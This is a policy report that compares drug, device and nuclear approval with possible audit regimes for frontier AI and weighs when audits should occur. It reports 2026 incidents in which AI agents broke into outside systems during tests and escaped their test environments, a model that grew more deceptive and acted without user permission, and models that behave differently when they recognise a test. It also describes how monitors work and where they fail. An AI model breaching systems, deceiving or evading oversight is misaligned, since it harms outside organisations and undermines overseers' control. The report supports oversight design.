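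Some evidence suggests that stricter approval prevents harm. In a 2016 study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Of those approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States, where the FDA demands more clinical evidence for such devices. Makers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first, so approval rules may not explain the whole difference. The study also predates the 2017 regulation, so it cannot show whether the regulation's benefits justify the backlog.

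### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States usually tests it in three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn about side effects and doses. In the second, they try it on up to several hundred patients. In the third, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients.

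Congress adopted these requirements for drugs after disasters. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required evidence that drugs were safe. In the early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Comparatively few American children were affected because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it without better data. Congress then required makers to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe.

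Late trials often overturn promising early results. In 2017 the FDA described 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had looked good in phase 2 clinical trials but failed in phase 3. Fourteen did not work, one was unsafe, and seven had both problems. An approval system that accepted the earlier evidence would have let these products reach patients.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid user fees to the FDA, which in return has committed to review deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for priority cases. A drug company cannot take its fee to a more lenient examiner, as a medical device maker can in Europe, but the industry as a whole negotiates the terms with the FDA every five years.

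Deadlines for drug reviews seem to have saved many more years of life than they took away. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had taken no more than about 56,000. However, they compared fast reviews with slow ones and did not estimate what would happen if drugs needed no review.

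Rushing to meet a deadline may be dangerous. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the FDA's review deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. But in 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to the deadline, in a study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. This may be because reviewers under pressure overlook problems, or because harder cases take longer.

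In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks. It authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the companies applied in November 2020, but only after a randomised trial with about 44,000 participants. In March 2020, it had authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for Covid-19 on much weaker evidence, and it revoked the authorisation in June. Both decisions were quick, and they differed mainly in the trials behind them.

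Critics say ordinary drug approval leads to deaths by keeping good drugs from patients. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Drug discovery also slowed in Britain in those years, though less, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall. Such losses are hard to weigh politically because the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, while people who die for lack of an earlier approval usually never know that it would have saved them.

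Many drug safety problems are found only after approval. Of the 222 drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, 71 (32%) had a safety problem after approval that led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, according to a 2005 study led by the FDA's David Graham.

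### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines the design, the site and the company before anyone may build or run a commercial reactor. It grants permission in stages. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), the start-up Radiant has applied for a licence to receive and store reactor fuel at a site in Tennessee, and would need separate licences for later steps.

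Once a plant is running, resident inspectors work there every day. The NRC has long kept at least two at each plant and, to prevent them from growing too close to the staff, limited how many years they may stay at one site.

Even permanent inspectors can miss a serious fault or fail to have it corrected. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's thick steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the owner delay an inspection that would probably have found the damage sooner. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner expense.

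Critics of the NRC mainly complain that it makes reactors too slow and too expensive to build. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, notes that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order suggests that hourly fees gave the agency a reason to work slowly. Applicants also spend heavily before the review begins. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said that its application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work.

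But licensing explains only part of the cost. The two reactors counted in the order are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owners waited about four years for a licence and then took more than eleven years to finish building. NuScale got its design certified, but its first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the electricity would have cost too much. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that falling productivity on building sites, as well as safety rules, had contributed to the rising cost of building American reactors.

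Delaying nuclear power can also lead to deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation from an American commercial reactor, and the NRC deserves some credit for that. But if its rules led utilities to build coal plants instead of reactors, more people may have died from air pollution from those plants.

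The executive order limits reviews of new reactors to 18 months. The NRC has also set deadlines of 18, 12 or 6 months for hearings in which the public can contest a licence. The hearings will now start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). In March 2026 the agency finished new rules that let designers show that a reactor is safe without following requirements written for older types (Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026)).

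The NRC is speeding up reactor reviews while losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November the agency also narrowed the role of its independent committee on reactor safety. It may be too early to see any harm, since a mistake in reviewing a reactor could take decades to cause an accident.

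### What AI regulation could copy

*Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approving frontier AI, argues that approval suits frontier models because all developers build them in similar stages, which give a regulator natural checkpoints. Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, is more doubtful. In a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell, he points out that the product is hard to define, that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the harms, and that many companies may modify or build on one model. Even with checkpoints, a regulator would still have to decide what results should stop a release.

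Review deadlines would also work well for AI models. They make delay predictable, and the FDA's experience suggests that a regulator can meet them if it has enough money and staff. The consequence of a missed deadline is also important. If the FDA is late, a drug remains unapproved, whereas under Gottheimer's bill a developer could deploy its model. His rule gives developers more certainty, but it also gives them a reason to hand over documents slowly, unless the review period pauses while the agency waits for the documents.

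Monitoring after approval can also work for AI, and it should be easier for a model that runs on the developer's own computers than for a drug, because the developer can see how people use the model and withdraw it within hours. But a regulator needs the legal power to order a withdrawal, as aviation authorities had when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. An order can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so almost all the protection for these models has to come before release.

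Re-approval after changes is also worth copying, because a regulator who examines only what the maker calls new can miss a small piece of software that makes an old design dangerous, as happened with the MAX. But a full review of every update would be impossible for products that change weekly. As a compromise for AI in medical devices, the FDA lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. This works for a tool that reads X-rays, where the maker might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. It would be much harder for a frontier model, because the developer often doesn't know what the next version will be able to do.

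Regulators could also copy the protections that Boeing's authorised representatives have had since 2022. These representatives can speak freely to FAA certification officials at any time, and Boeing must investigate claims that managers interfered with their work and report the results to the FAA. The agreements that AI companies have signed so far include no comparable protection for staff who talk to outside assessors.

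### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft designs stay on the market for decades. If Boeing sells a plane for 20 years after a five-year review, the review takes a quarter as long as the sales period. For an AI model that stays ahead of its competitors for four months, the same proportion would allow one month for review, but the model's short lead doesn't reduce the work of auditing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors of AI rarely get more than a few weeks, while certification in aviation and nuclear power takes months.

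Engineers also know far more about how an aircraft can fail than about how an AI model can. As a rule of thumb, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. No test programme could fly enough hours to demonstrate that. If no catastrophic failure occurred in the MAX 10's 2,000 hours in the air, the 3/n rule could show only that such failures probably occur less than once in about 670 hours. The FAA can accept the much lower figure because manufacturers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and how those parts interact. Nobody can break a frontier model into parts with known failure rates, so its auditor has to rely much more heavily on tests. Even in aviation, the calculation fails if an assumption is wrong, such as the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds.

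Doctors broadly agree on how to test a medicine and interpret the results, because a trial can count how many patients died with the drug and how many died without it. For frontier models, even skilled evaluators struggle to agree on a single measure of ability, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a tumour can't do. Attackers use human ingenuity to look for ways around a model's safeguards, whereas a tumour can't plan a way around its treatment.

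These difficulties often don't arise in high-risk uses of AI. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors using the AI found at least as many cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. A regulator could require a trial like this before hospitals use such a tool, much as the FDA does for drugs. Auditors of hiring tools can also use a simple measure, selection rates.

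Finally, these industries have had many accidents to learn from, and the law requires someone to investigate them. Indonesian officials spent a year on their final report about the first MAX crash, and other countries used the findings. By contrast, the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack worked on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. An AI regulator could start building a comparable record by investigating every serious incident and publishing the causes, even before it knows how to approve a model.

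## When should an audit take place?

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their models, so an audit just before public release would have come too late. Such an audit also can't cover changes the developer makes afterwards. Frontier models therefore need outside checks at several points, though not all of these have to be full audits. Timing is simpler for high-risk uses. A hiring tool, for example, harms nobody until it is used, so a check before its first use is early enough.

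The table lists eight moments at which a law could require an audit of a frontier model or its developer.

| Moment | Harm an audit could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Escape or theft through weak security | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Before use inside the company | Damage by a model with staff permissions | Harm during training and earlier tests |
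| Before staged access | Misuse by the first customers | Problems that appear only in wide use |
| Before public release | Misuse by the public | Harm inside the company; later changes |
| Before publishing weights | Permanent spread of a dangerous model | What users later add to the model |
| After a major change | New risks from tools, retraining or looser safeguards | Many small changes that add up |
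| After an incident | A repeat of the incident | The first incident, and any that nobody notices |
| On a fixed calendar | Gradual decline in security and procedures | Models released between two audits |

"Deployment" could mean any of the four moments from using a model internally to publishing its weights. Under Illinois's definition, a company that runs a model only on its own computers has not deployed it.

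### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. A law requiring an audit before public release would not have applied to that model.

An audit of a different OpenAI model might have revealed the problem before the attack. The behaviour behind the attack appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company then missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An auditor with a broader assignment at that time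 could have found the behaviour in the research environment's records.

More thorough tests of OpenAI's public products would probably not have helped. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, an auditor could have truthfully reported that those guardrails worked while less protected models were breaking out elsewhere in the company.

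Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models was internal, so an audit required before release would never have covered it. For the other two, an auditor who read the test records before release might have discovered a breach sooner, but only a check of the test environment before the tests began could have prevented it. Auditors run hacking tests too, and AISI's tests in July led to actions against real people, so somebody should also check the auditor's test environment.

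The third case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Goyal and colleagues list the breach of Australian government websites by autonomous OpenAI agents among the events that led to calls for better oversight. The agents were still in training or testing, so an audit of a finished product would again have missed them. An earlier check of which outside systems the agents could reach would have been more likely to catch the problem.

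A check before release catches some problems in time. In September, OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead with a task without the user's permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, describes how the company cancelled the release. These faults would have mattered most to customers, none of whom had the model yet.

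### Before a training run

Before a large training run, the auditor has no finished model to test but can examine the security of the computers, the limits on what the model can reach, and the results of smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used such evidence in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models. Tests of smaller models may not show what a larger one will be able to do, so the auditor needs to look again during the run.

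In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

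The safety case would have to explain how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, confines it and monitors it. Another member of the team would then write a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team would have to reply. The senior reviewers would include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time.

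This is mostly a plan for internal review. The reviewers work for the company, and the chief scientist may well want the run to go ahead. But the guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, so an outsider could take over the dissenter's job or review the dissent report. A law could require this without defining a safe training method.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. A good safety case for a sealed training environment provides little evidence about what the model will do once an engineer gives it access to the company's code. In November OpenAI described a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released outside the company (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

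### Before use inside the company

Internal use can be riskier than public use, because staff may give a model wide permissions and fewer restrictions. In one case, a model took actions that OpenAI considered misaligned during long sessions with employees. When OpenAI replayed a small set of those sessions with a new monitor, it caught considerably more of the actions than OpenAI had caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. A short audit before internal use might not have included sessions long enough to show the problem. A limited internal trial followed by a second check would therefore be safer than a single check.

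Some companies' policies already cover part of this period. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law, covers internal models only "in some cases."

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the law to cover the whole period. On November 30 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he also proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

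The reason for the wait is that AI already speeds up AI research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believes AI itself caused much of the acceleration. A new model with a hidden fault could pass the fault on to its successor before an auditor finds it.

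The wait would also give auditors time to work. A four-week audit fits into 60 days, and METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research would fit into 90. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days from the end of training (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). An auditor could do little in that time beyond repeating some of the company's tests, unless the audit had begun during training.

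### Before publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only one of these steps that a developer can't undo, so the auditor has to predict what skilled users could do with the model in the years after release, including after they retrain it. The auditor should also allow for better tools. A model that narrowly fails to write a working exploit today might succeed next year with the same weights and better software around it.

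A developer could reduce this uncertainty by hosting the model for a few months before publishing the weights. Real use would reveal some faults while the developer could still fix them. The delay would burden researchers and companies that need to run the model on their own computers, and hosted use wouldn't show what happens after somebody retrains it.

### Changes to a hosted model

A hosted model can become more dangerous without a new name or a public announcement. Suppose an auditor finds that a model answers questions about software flaws but cannot run code. A month later, the developer connects it to a tool that runs code. The weights are the same, but the model can now test its own exploits and correct the ones that fail. A developer may also increase the risk by loosening a filter because customers complain about refusals.

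Retraining can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's alignment tests, so customers can infer little about a new version from a favourable report on the previous one.

Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or a new integration increases the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But the developer decides whether the risk has increased, which weakens the requirement. A law could instead list changes that always require a review, such as giving the model permission to run code or removing a safeguard that the audit relied on.

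Small updates can also add up to a large change, even if each one stays below the threshold for a new audit. Suppose a law requires an audit if an update raises a model's success at writing exploits by more than five percentage points. Ten updates that each add three points would take the model from 20% to 50% without an audit. If each update were compared with the version the auditor last examined, rather than with the previous update, the second one would trigger an audit.

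### Yearly audits, event-triggered audits and monitoring

With a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, the next audit starts an average of six months after a fault that arises on a random day. Quarterly audits would cut that average to about six weeks, but would take far more of the auditors' and the developer's time. A yearly audit works better for things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release and how seriously managers take bad news. It can also cover the whole company, including models that will never reach the public.

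An event-triggered audit starts sooner, but only if the law counts the event as a trigger. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger compulsory reporting under California's SB 53, whose narrow definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. An audit law with the same definition would not have required an audit after the breach. A better trigger would be a model gaining unauthorised access to any outside system, even during testing.

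If an event is meant to trigger an audit, the developer also has to notice it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found they already had been. Victims should therefore be able to trigger an audit too.

METR acknowledges in an article by The Decoder that a full investigation of such an incident, including which training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. The outside investigators at OpenAI had six days. A narrower first report can establish the basic facts quickly if the records survive. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, which would help an auditor even if the developer did not intend to hide anything.

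Continuous monitoring is the fastest of these methods. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a critical security breach and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. An agent can still do damage in an hour, and a monitor may miss behaviour its designers did not expect.

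The developer runs this monitoring, so it becomes part of an independent audit only if an outsider checks it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools. An auditor could have found this gap by comparing a list of everything the company was running with a list of what it monitored. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the fact that outsiders usually step in after something has gone wrong, and notes that the Pentagon stations inspectors inside weapons factories while work is under way. Embedded evaluators could do the same job at an AI company.

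Brundage and colleagues would combine all three methods. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for things that change from day to day, such as a model's settings. An audit's conclusion would lapse automatically if monitoring showed that one of its assumptions no longer held. Customers would then know not to rely on a report about safeguards the developer had since removed.

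### The cost to research

Repeated audits could slow research considerably for little gain. Most training runs cause no incident, and an auditor who examines the same model four times may learn little from the last three. In the earlier estimate, auditing 48 releases a year would take about 42 full-time auditors. Requiring a full audit of each model before training, internal use, staged access and public release would take 167. At four weeks each, the four audits would also take 16 weeks, about as long as a new model stays ahead of its competitors.

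Companies that have taken such precautions report delays and higher costs. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this a substantial delay, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI).

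One reply is that incidents also delay research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then had to decide for each project whether it could safely resume, and it also paused some training for two weeks. An earlier check that prevented the attack could have taken much longer than a week and still saved the company time.

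Common rules would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited this disadvantage when it called for shared standards on November 30. OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. However, Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

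Auditors can also avoid repeating their work. If each model had one full audit of 40 person-weeks and three checks of ten person-weeks each, covering only what had changed, the 48 releases would need about 73 auditors instead of 167. The checks could run alongside training and the developer's own tests, so few would need to cause delays. Legislators could also reserve the checks before and during training for the largest runs and for models with strong hacking skills.
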